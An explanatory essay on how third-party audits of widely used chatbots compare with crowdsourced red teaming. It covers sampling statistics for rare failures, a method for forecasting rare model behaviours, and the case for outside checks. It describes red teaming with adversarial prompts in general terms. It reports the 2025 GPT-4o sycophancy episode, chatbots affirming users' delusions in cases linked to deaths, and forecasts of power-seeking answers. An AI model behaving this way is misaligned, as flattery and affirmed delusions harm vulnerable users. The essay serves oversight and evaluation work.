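# Third-party audits of widely used AI chatbots, and how they compare with crowdsourced red teaming

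## Basic terms for audits, evaluations and red teaming

An AI chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The most popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) observes that the companies that sell them do most of the testing. Outsiders test chatbots too. In a third-party audit, a qualified examiner independent of the company gathers evidence about the chatbot, and often about the company, and states whether certain claims are true or certain standards are met. In crowdsourced red teaming, an organiser invites many people to try to make the chatbot misbehave, usually for prizes or points, and collects what they find.

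Auditing and red teaming both took their vocabulary from older fields, and people who write about AI use the borrowed words loosely. Suppose a company offers a general-purpose chatbot and states on its website that the chatbot handles conversations about self-harm safely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, lists the facilitation of self-harm among the harms that arise from people's interactions with AI and don't fit neatly under "misuse" or "unintended behavior". A parent or a regulator will want to know whether the company's statement is true. That depends on what "the chatbot" refers to and what counts as handling these conversations "safely".

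### The model and the deployed system

The model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers called weights that a computer uses to produce text in response to text. People who open a chatbot app use a deployed system, which is the model plus the instructions the company places before every conversation, the filters that screen messages, any tools such as web search, any memory of earlier chats, and the monitoring that may flag a conversation for staff. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a deployed system, such as a refusal the company has trained into the model, a filter, or an account ban.

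The claim about self-harm can fail at either level. A test of the model alone can make the product look worse than it is, because a filter might catch the model's dangerous replies before the user sees them. Such a test can also miss problems in the product, such as a memory feature that carries a despairing mood from one chat into the next even though the model answers every question well. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when someone examines one part of a system, or a simplified version of it, and draws a conclusion about the whole. They apply the idea to companies as well as to software. A tester could examine the complete product carefully and still not learn that nobody at the company reads the alerts.

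One model also reaches people through many products. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report AI failures, gives the example of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Claude comes in several families, versions and modes, and people reach it through a website, a programming interface, or another company's product, such as the code editor Cursor. A developer who receives a complaint needs to know the version and the channel before fixing anything, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Company documents make the distinction between a model and a system even less clear. Developers publish "model cards" and "system cards" to describe what they release, but Brundage and colleagues note that in practice each often covers the other's subject.

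### Evaluation, verification and audit

Evaluation is the broadest of these terms. It covers any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. For example, to evaluate how a chatbot responds when a user talks about self-harm, testers might write 500 such conversations, run them through the product, and have clinicians grade the replies. Deciding whether the measured result is good enough requires a separate judgement.

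Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. A company's claim that its chatbot "handles conversations about self-harm safely" is too vague to check. The company would have to say something narrower, for instance that the chatbot shows a crisis line whenever a user states an intention to self-harm, or that clinicians reviewed the test conversations before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders who work with AI companies mostly measure things and seldom confirm claims, partly because the companies have made few claims specific enough to confirm.

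ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for this kind of work published by two international standards bodies, uses "verification" only for claims about past events or results already obtained, and "validation" for claims about an intended future use. The chatbot company's sentence contains both kinds of claim. Records can confirm that the company ran its tests and reported the results correctly. The promise that next month's conversations will go well depends on an inference from the tests to real use, which can fail even if every record is accurate.

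An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party that ends in a stated conclusion about claims or about compliance with standards. The auditor may run evaluations and verify claims along the way, but an audit also requires a judgement. In the example, the auditor asks whether the company meets the requirements for handling self-harm safely. ISO/IEC specify that somebody must define those requirements before the audit begins, since otherwise the auditor would not know what evidence to collect. The requirements might cover what a reply must contain, how soon a person must look at a flagged conversation, and who approves a change to the model. The auditor would then study the chatbot's replies, read test records and interview staff.

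If nobody has written such requirements, the auditor can hold the company to its own promises, but a company that promises little will pass easily. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply outside standards too, including informal best practice. They also propose giving each audit an assurance level, a label for how much confidence the conclusion deserves and which assumptions the auditor left untested. The label addresses an old complaint about financial audits. Accountants offer "reasonable assurance", but much of the public believes that a clean audit rules out fraud. The profession calls this difference the expectations gap.

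### Who does the testing

The weight given to a set of test conversations with a chatbot depends on who wrote them and who could suppress the result. A test run by the company's safety team is the company's own test. If the company hires a firm of psychologists, tells them what to examine and keeps the findings, it is a contractor's test, regardless of the psychologists' expertise. A third-party test is run by an assessor independent of both the developer and its customer.

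Two communities number the parties to an evaluation differently. Longpre and colleagues call in-house evaluation first-party, contracted evaluation second-party, and independent evaluation third-party. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an older usage, in which the first party is the supplier and the second party is the purchaser or user. ISO/IEC follow the older usage and count an outside consultant's work as first-party when the consultant acts on a company's behalf and under its control. The hired psychologists are therefore a second party in Longpre and colleagues' terms but a first party in ISO/IEC's, and the word "contractor" avoids this confusion.

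Even the term "third-party" is used loosely. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's own tests by repeating or reviewing them, apply methods of their own choosing to see whether the safety conclusions hold up, or supplement the developer's staff with extra expertise or extra hands. The report describes this last job as less about evaluating safety claims. It is useful work, but when the developer directs it, it counts as the developer's own testing under ISO/IEC's rule about control. A reader who sees "third-party tested" on the self-harm claim therefore has reason to ask who chose the test conversations.

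ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority. They treat impartiality, meaning freedom from bias or conflicts of interest, as a separate property. An institute that chooses its own methods and answers to nobody at the company may still have a conflict of interest if it hopes the company will hire it again next year.

### Red teaming, bug bounties and crowds

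Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. Red teamers in computer security break into networks, while those who test chatbots usually type messages to them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after a 2024 hacker conference that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for testing a language model with adversarial prompts, which are messages written to get around its restrictions. Trying to steal the model or break into the servers around it is a different test that needs different skills, and CSET (2024) warned that neither test can replace the other.

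Three arrangements are called red teaming or something similar. In the first, a company hires experts. To test the self-harm claim, it might hire clinicians and experienced prompt writers for several weeks, brief them on the product, and ask them to find conversations in which the safeguards fail.

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders who find and report faults. Longpre and colleagues found that bounties for AI products focus mainly on conventional security flaws and often exclude harmful content, which companies route to separate feedback channels. Many programmes would therefore reject a report that a chatbot had mishandled a conversation about self-harm. Anthropic runs a bounty for model safety, but Longpre and colleagues say it is open only to invited researchers.

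In crowdsourced red teaming, an organiser invites many outsiders, mostly non-specialists, to attack the system through the user interface or a copy of it. The best-known exercises have taken place at DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in the United States. Crowd events and bounties overlap. Salesforce, a software company that uses both, distinguishes them mainly by format. A hackathon brings a large group together for a set period, whereas people work on a bounty in their own time and the offer may stay open indefinitely.

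All three arrangements need a rule for what counts as a failure, and no standard rule exists. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects. A reply that offers a crisis line and then continues the dark story the user asked for could be a flaw under one company's policy and intended behaviour under another's. The number of failures counted in a contest therefore depends on the rule used as well as on the chatbot.

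Red teaming is one of several forms of evaluation. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an earlier piece from CSET, called it a single phase in a broader process and warned lawmakers against using the term for AI testing in general. That modest role is in some tension with practitioners' ambitions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on red teaming by the public, describes the main objective as coverage, meaning a comprehensive view of all the ways a system can do harm. A few weeks of red teaming will not cover every way a conversation about self-harm can go. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends combining red teaming with other tests and moving beyond single automated exchanges, because some behaviour emerges only over sustained use. That advice fits the self-harm example, since a person in distress may talk to the same chatbot every night for a month.

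### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Testers also differ in how much of the system they can see. With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to the system and sees only its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. White-box access lets a tester see and work with the model's weights and internal states, and train the model further to find out what it can be made to do.

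When a tester mentions self-harm and the chatbot replies with the number of a crisis line, a tester with only black-box access cannot tell whether the model wrote that reply or a filter inserted it. Casper and colleagues point out that such a tester cannot study the filters separately from the rest of the system. The difference may not matter to someone using the app, but it matters a good deal if the company also sells the model to other firms without the filter.

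Casper and colleagues add a category, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how the company built and runs the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results. Other writers count some of this information as white-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and the training procedure but usually not the training data, while the glossary in Brundage and colleagues does include the training data. A reader therefore cannot know from the phrase "white-box audit" alone whether the auditor saw the training data.

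### Two traditions

Auditing comes from finance. Brundage and colleagues trace modern financial auditing to the nineteenth century, when capital began to cross borders on a large scale, notably to pay for American railroads. After the energy company Enron collapsed in scandal, the United States passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which raised expectations about auditors' independence. Product safety developed a similar practice, in which independent laboratories test goods against written standards. The mark of one such laboratory, UL, appears on about 22 billion products a year. The European Union requires an accredited outside body to examine certain high-risk products. In both fields, an outsider compares evidence with a standard and states a conclusion that others can rely on.

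CSET traces the term "red teaming" to Cold War military simulations in which the "enemy" team was red and the home team blue. Security professionals adopted it, and companies began hiring penetration testers, who break into a system under agreed rules and report how they did it. Over the past three decades, the security community has also developed norms for how uninvited outsiders should report flaws, so that the maker can fix them before criminals exploit them. Bug bounties pay outsiders for these reports. This arrangement fits AI imperfectly because, as Longpre and colleagues observe, a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. The same message may get a bad reply on one attempt and a good one on the next.

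An auditor gives an opinion on a claim, while an attacker produces examples of failure. As Brundage and colleagues point out about penetration testing, an easy break-in shows that the defences are weak, but a failed attempt does not show that they are strong. They want auditors to use adversarial testing for security and misuse, so one engagement can include both methods, but the two methods still support different conclusions. A contestant who draws one dangerous reply from the chatbot has refuted the claim that it never gives one. An auditor who finds that the company's test records are complete and that its staff answer alerts on time has supported a claim about the company's conduct, but has not shown how the chatbot will answer its next user.

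## Why rare failures matter when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users

A chatbot that answers one user well may still give another a dangerous answer. How many people get a dangerous answer depends on how often the chatbot fails and how many people use it. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, according to a table of OpenAI's disclosures in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). On 29 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the number had reached 1.2 billion, according to *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI still put it at more than 1.2 billion in early December. If ChatGPT had failed at a constant rate throughout, it would now fail twelve times as many people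 each week as it did in November 2023.

These are OpenAI's own counts, and they don't all measure the same thing. The billion "active users" the company announced in July 2026 included users of its programming tool and other products (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). The calculations below use the weekly figure for ChatGPT.

### Expected failures and the rule of three

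The prevalence of a failure is the probability p that an ordinary conversation contains it. In N conversations, the expected number that contain the failure is Np. If p is 1 in 10,000 and each of the 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation a week, about 120,000 conversations would contain the failure every week. The real number would probably be higher, since one conversation a week is the minimum for a weekly user.

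A tester would like to find the failure before the users do. If the tester draws n conversations at random, each is clean with probability 1 − p, so the test misses the failure altogether with probability

(1 − p)^n

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, auditors who test 500 conversations have a 95% chance of missing it, and those who test 20,000 still have about a 14% chance of missing it.

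In practice the tester doesn't know p and wants to learn what a clean test rules out. The rule of three gives a quick answer: if n random conversations contain no failure, then p is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To derive the rule, find the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n. The tester rules out any higher failure rate because it would make a clean test less than 5% likely. The 95% means that a tester who follows this procedure will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty, not that the chatbot has a 95% probability of being safe.

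Suppose a company tests 20,000 random conversations and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3/20,000, or 1.5 failures per 10,000 conversations. At 1.2 billion conversations a week, that rate would mean 180,000 failures a week. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need to test about 3 million conversations and find no failures, and even that rate would mean 1,200 failures a week. At two minutes per conversation, clinicians would need 100,000 hours to read them all, which is about a year of full-time work for fifty people.

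A single failure doesn't raise the upper bound on the failure rate much. By the same reasoning, the bound after one failure is about 4.7/n, so one bad conversation in 20,000 raises it from 1.5 to about 2.4 per 10,000. That conversation does prove that the failure can happen, which remains uncertain after a test with no failures.

This arithmetic counts failures but doesn't measure their harm. In a week, 180,000 replies that encourage self-harm would do far more harm than 180,000 clumsy replies about it. For some failures, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon, the probability of even one matters more than the expected number.

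### How many users are in distress

The number of conversations about self-harm limits how many of them a chatbot can mishandle. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. That same month, OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so these estimates can be converted into numbers of people.

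| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row. If the shares have stayed the same, 1.2 billion weekly users would include about 1.8 million people with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That assumption is quite uncertain, because OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods and users changed.

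These percentages describe the people who come to ChatGPT, not how often it fails them, and it may answer most of them well. OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's standards by an estimated 65% in real conversations about suicide and self-harm. The post does not give the rate before or after the update, so readers can't work out how many people received a bad reply.

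A random sample also provides little information about a small group. If each user has one conversation, a sample of 20,000 will contain only about 30 from users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even if all 30 go well, the failure rate among such users could still be as high as about 10%, by the rule of three. That would be 180,000 of the 1.8 million people, the same number as before.

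A tester can get a much tighter bound for this group by looking only at its conversations. If 500 real conversations drawn at random from the group contained no failures, the bound would fall to 0.6%, or about 10,800 people a week. But the company holds the conversations, so an outsider would need access to its records to draw that sample.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the tester samples conversations at random from real use, that the conversations are independent, and that the judge recognises a failure. Chatbot tests regularly violate all three assumptions.

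Testers usually write their own conversations, and people in distress may not write the way testers imagine. A test that finds no failures therefore bounds the failure rate only for the kind of conversations the testers wrote. Companies also choose hard cases on purpose. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored the updated GPT-5 at 91% compliance with its standards, against 77% for the earlier version. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it says the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test is good for comparing two versions of a model but can't measure how common failures are in ordinary use, so it would be a mistake to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people and conclude that there are 108,000 failures a week.

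Even a random sample goes out of date. Users bring new problems, and the company changes the product, so last month's bound may not hold this month.

Test conversations are not independent if the tester reuses material. Suppose the 20,000 conversations consist of 200 opening messages, each run 100 times. If runs of the same message tend to succeed or fail together, the tester learns much less than from 20,000 independent conversations. In the extreme case, where all runs of a message have the same result, the sample is equivalent to only 200 conversations, and the bound rises from 0.015% to 1.5%. Failures can also cluster in actual use. The expected number is still Np, but there may be almost none for months and then an enormous number in one weekend after a faulty update.

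Deciding which replies count as failures is perhaps the least reliable step. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. Clinicians who graded replies in serious mental health situations for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time, though they would presumably agree more often on easier cases. Still, if two clinicians disagree on roughly one reply in four, a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000 makes sense only for failures so blatant that nearly every clinician would recognise them.

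Judging is even harder when no single message is alarming. In a later safety update, OpenAI describes signs of risk as subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary conversation. A grader who reads one reply at a time will miss these signs.

False alarms cause the opposite problem. OpenAI compares its detection of distress to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a detector catches 99% of unsafe conversations and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Among a million conversations, 100 of which are unsafe, it would flag 99 of those and about 1,000 harmless ones, so there would be about eleven times as many flags as unsafe conversations. The table above calls for the same caution because OpenAI's post gives no error rates for its detector. A false-alarm rate of only 0.05% of users would account for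 most of the 0.07% in the first row, though missed cases would make the reported figure lower.

### Forecasting from a small test

Nobody can read 3 million conversations for every kind of failure, so it would be useful to learn more from each conversation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested their method on Anthropic's models.

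An ordinary test puts each query to the model once and records a pass or a fail, so it doesn't show how often the model fails. A model that complies with a dangerous request once in 100 tries will probably refuse on a single try and pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to that query shows the unwanted behaviour, which is 1% in this example.

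Testers then look at the queries most likely to elicit a harmful response. In a test of 1,000 queries, they can measure how dangerous the worst 1% are and how much more dangerous the worst 0.1% are. If that trend continues, they can extrapolate to the worst 0.001%, which is roughly the single worst query among 100,000.

The extension relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, the theory suggests an approximately straight line:

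log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to rarer queries. From the forecast they compute the aggregate risk, which is the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The overall risk of a failure can be high even when no single query looks dangerous. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. If every query has the same probability p of causing a failure, the probability of at least one in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is also the probability that a test of n random queries catches the failure.

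To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries as the "test" and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, which served as the "deployment". The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low, which would make a model seem safer than it is, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. When they forecast aggregate risk from 1,000 queries, the typical error was about a factor of 20, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

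A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 is inaccurate by most standards. It may still be worth having if the alternative is a test that found no failures and no forecast.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted the replies that contained a keyword indicating harmful content. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. A tester with only black-box access would have to use this slower approach, because the faster one requires the model's internal probabilities. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often different developer instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers,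 again with much smaller errors than the simpler method. Those tests used artificial multiple-choice questions, and the researchers concede that a model may behave differently in open conversation.

A more basic limitation is that the method assumes test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it addresses the size of the test but not the sampling problem. It also assumes that attackers don't adapt, but real attackers change their wording when the model refuses. The experiments extended forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to 1.2 billion weekly conversations would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but their experiments can't confirm it. The rule of three gives weaker bounds because it assumes nothing about how danger is distributed across queries. The forecasts reach further by assuming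 that a line through ten points stays straight, so they are more useful as an early warning than as a guarantee.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Rarity is only one reason why tests miss failures. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided to change the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

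A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks the update had passed. OpenAI had tested the model on prepared questions, run its usual safety evaluations, and had its own experts spend time talking to the model. It had also run an A/B test, in which a company gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

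The update generally did well on the prepared tests, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, rather than the harm that too much agreement could do to a lonely person. In the A/B test, people seemed to like the new model, though some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

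A larger A/B test would not have helped. The behaviour was noticeable within days, so it can hardly have been a one-in-a-million event, and the test very likely contained many examples of it. But the test relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and people often like to hear that they are right. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the sycophancy. The company was therefore checking the model partly with the same kind of feedback that had probably made it more sycophantic, and including ten times as many users would only have made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

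The update also combined several changes, including how the model used memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

All of this comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose, though the account is unflattering. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour and personality problems block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.

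## The argument for checking AI companies from outside

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update may be complete and accurate, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. The case for third-party audits starts from this problem. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Chatbots can cause serious harm.
2. Outsiders cannot see most of the evidence that would show whether a chatbot's safeguards work.
3. The companies that hold this evidence have reasons to read it favourably.
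4. Publishing all of it would expose trade secrets, private conversations and weaknesses that attackers could use.
5. Therefore, a party that the public can trust should inspect the private evidence and publish a conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues defend a version of this argument. Some of them work for organisations that stand to gain if it is accepted, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models, and the AI Underwriting Company, which works on insurance for AI. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but not to reject it.

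The conclusion follows from the four premises only if a competent, independent inspector exists and the inspection is worth its cost. Much of the disagreement about audits is about these two conditions.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

In December 2025, 42 US attorneys general (2025) wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and other chatbot companies about conversations that they linked to deaths and injuries. Their list includes the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, a murder-suicide in Connecticut, and hospital stays for psychosis. In many of these incidents, they wrote, the chatbot encouraged a user's delusions or assured the user that these were not delusions. When one user questioned what was happening, the chatbot told them, "that's how I know you're sane".

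The attorneys general took most of these cases from news reports. A news report can show that a troubling conversation came before a death, but seldom that the conversation caused it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and some of them would have come to harm whatever the chatbot replied. To measure how much the replies matter, researchers would need to compare many conversations and learn what happened to the users afterwards.

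It is therefore plausible that chatbots can cause serious harm, but nobody has shown how often they do. The argument for audits depends only on such harm being plausible. Measuring how often it happens will require conversation records that the companies hold.

### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can open a chatbot and test it. GPT-4o's sycophancy became obvious within days, without anyone having to inspect OpenAI's files. Private evidence matters more when a failure is rare or depends on what the company's staff do. An outsider can't draw a random sample of real conversations with users in distress, find out how long a flagged conversation waits for a human reader, or read the tests a company chose not to publish.

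Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still rely on publicly available information and products. Assessors can rarely tell from these whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Developers who grant deeper access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

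Even state governments have struggled to get evidence. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's opinion piece for the privacy association IAPP, describes the evidence they share as limited material, such as chat logs and whistleblower accounts. The lawsuits may bring out more, since a court can order a company to hand over documents. But a lawsuit usually starts after the harm has happened, and lawyers will look for evidence that helps their side.

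### Whether companies can judge themselves

A company that delays a launch loses revenue and may fall behind its rivals, while much of the harm from a bad launch falls on other people. These incentives can affect a decision even if nobody lies. The evidence on the GPT-4o update was ambiguous, for instance, and OpenAI decided to launch it.

Companies also have reasons to find their own faults, since scandals drive customers away and lawsuits are expensive. These incentives are strongest when a failure is easy to notice and trace to one product. They are much weaker for a slow harm such as emotional dependence, which users may never report and may even make the product look popular.

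One response is to change the incentives. The attorneys general asked companies to separate safety decisions from the pursuit of revenue, and to judge employees and leaders partly on safety outcomes. Someone would still have to check that the companies had done this.

The industry holds that outside assessment complements internal safety work but does not replace it. The Frontier Model Forum's reason is that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and how they were developed. This is true, and auditors would depend on that knowledge, but it would be an argument against audits only if someone proposed abolishing the internal teams.

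The Forum also gives a good argument for outside checks. When outsiders repeat a developer's tests, it says, they often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer ran them, hidden biases in the scoring, or results that change with small differences in wording. An honest company can have all of these problems, so outside checks would be useful even if no company read its own evidence too favourably.

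The Forum's support has limits. Its report concentrates on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and does not cover broader AI auditing. It also describes developers as choosing when to engage assessors and how deep the assessment should go, which lets a company keep outsiders away from the product it is least sure about.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, argues that corporate safety teams are too small to evaluate the full range of risks from a general-purpose technology. It wants Congress to empower thousands of university researchers to stress-test AI systems, including after release. More testers would find more faults, but researchers who see only what a user sees would not know what the company's records contain. Their work could supplement an audit but not replace it.

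### Whether transparency would be enough

If secrecy is the problem, companies could publish more of their evidence, much of which would do no harm in public. OpenAI could have published the failure rates behind its 65% reduction without helping attackers. The attorneys general asked for similar disclosures, including safety test results before each launch, a public log of incidents, and statistics on complaints about sycophancy.

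Other evidence is harder to release. A full description of how a filter works would help people get around it, and people who discuss suicide with a chatbot have a strong claim to privacy. But even if full publication would be dangerous, companies could still publish a great deal.

The better reason to want an auditor is that readers can't check a published number. Suppose a company reports one failure in 10,000 conversations. Readers can't tell whether it used a random sample and strict graders or easy conversations and lenient graders, or whether it ran the test five times and published the best result. An auditor with access to the records could look at all five runs. Brundage and colleagues add that much of the material takes expertise to interpret, so most readers would have to rely on someone else's judgement even if the release were honest and complete.

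### Private auditors or government institutes

Governments already test AI systems, notably through the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that testers from the two bodies had found ways around its safeguards, and that it had fixed flaws and strengthened its defences in response. Outside testing can therefore improve a product that the developer has already tested, though the reports don't show how many faults the outside testers missed.

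A government institute doesn't depend on the audited company for income, whereas private auditors usually do. It may also have access to classified knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer a field of private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise, staff and speed. They also want auditors to be free from both political and commercial influence, which is hard for a government body. In June 2026, according to The Indian Express' *US state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI*, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily let the government oversee new models before release. The same month, his administration barred Anthropic from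 giving foreign nationals access to two new systems. A company may hesitate to show its weaknesses to a government institute if that government can restrict the company's sales on national security grounds.

The two approaches can be combined. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to inspect companies, while a non-profit body whose standards need government approval oversees the auditors. This plan relies on the government to supervise auditors competently, but that takes fewer specialists than inspecting every company.

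### Learning, buyers and insurance

Auditors could also be useful to the companies they audit. Suppose three chatbot makers each find that training on thumbs-up ratings makes their models flatter users. Each may be embarrassed by the problem and keep it private. An auditor who works with all three would recognise the pattern and could look for it at a fourth company. Brundage and colleagues hope auditing will help the industry update its standards from real outcomes in this way. Auditors would need to see enough companies to notice such patterns, and their contracts would need to let them share general lessons while protecting each company's secrets.

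Outside audits can also help buyers. A hospital can try out a chatbot, but it can't inspect the developer's records, and it would be wasteful for a thousand hospitals to repeat the same tests. A shared audit would spread the cost. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, especially for health and defence. The value to buyers depends on how demanding the audits are, because a certificate that every product earns doesn't help anyone choose.

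Insurance could give companies a financial reason to volunteer for audits. Suppose two chatbot companies could each face a $100 million claim. The careful one has a 1% chance of such a claim each year and the careless one has a 5% chance, so their expected annual losses are $1 million and $5 million. An insurer that can't tell them apart must charge each about $3 million to break even. The careful company may find this too expensive and go uninsured, leaving the insurer with only the careless company, which it must charge $5 million. If a $500,000 audit can show that the first company is careful, that company can pay $1.5 million for the audit and a $1 million premium combined, rather than $3 million for insurance alone.

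The example assumes that the insurer knows the two probabilities, but insurers have little experience of claims against chatbot makers. An auditor can find that a company follows good practice without establishing that its chance of a large claim is 1% rather than 3%. Also, if 10,000 businesses use the same chatbot and a faulty update breaks it, they may all claim in the same week, so insuring more of them makes the insurer's position worse.

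Insurers will also have no reason to demand audits for risks that they exclude from their policies. Brundage and colleagues say that insurers have asked governments to settle questions about such exclusions, and urge governments to answer quickly, either way. They also want governments to buy from leading AI companies only if those companies have explicit cover for AI-related risks. Even with such cover, insurance can only encourage companies to prevent harms that somebody might successfully claim for, and insurers are unlikely to consider harms such as a user slowly becoming lonelier.

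### Cost and false comfort

The Frontier Model Forum warns that fully repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. Audit costs also favour large companies. A $1 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 10% of the revenue of one that earns $10 million.

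Brundage and colleagues limit the burden by aiming their proposal at "frontier" systems, which they define as general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best available. This spares most small firms, but it may also spare some of the products that worry the attorneys general, whose letter went to makers of companion chatbots such as Chai AI and Nomi AI as well as to the largest developers. A companion app can harm a lonely teenager even if its technology is far behind the best available. For such harms, the number and vulnerability of a product's users would be a better basis for requiring an audit than its capabilities.

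An audit report that finds no problems may also mislead people. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and they want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions fail. An audit of ChatGPT in March 2025 would have revealed little about the update released on 24 April.

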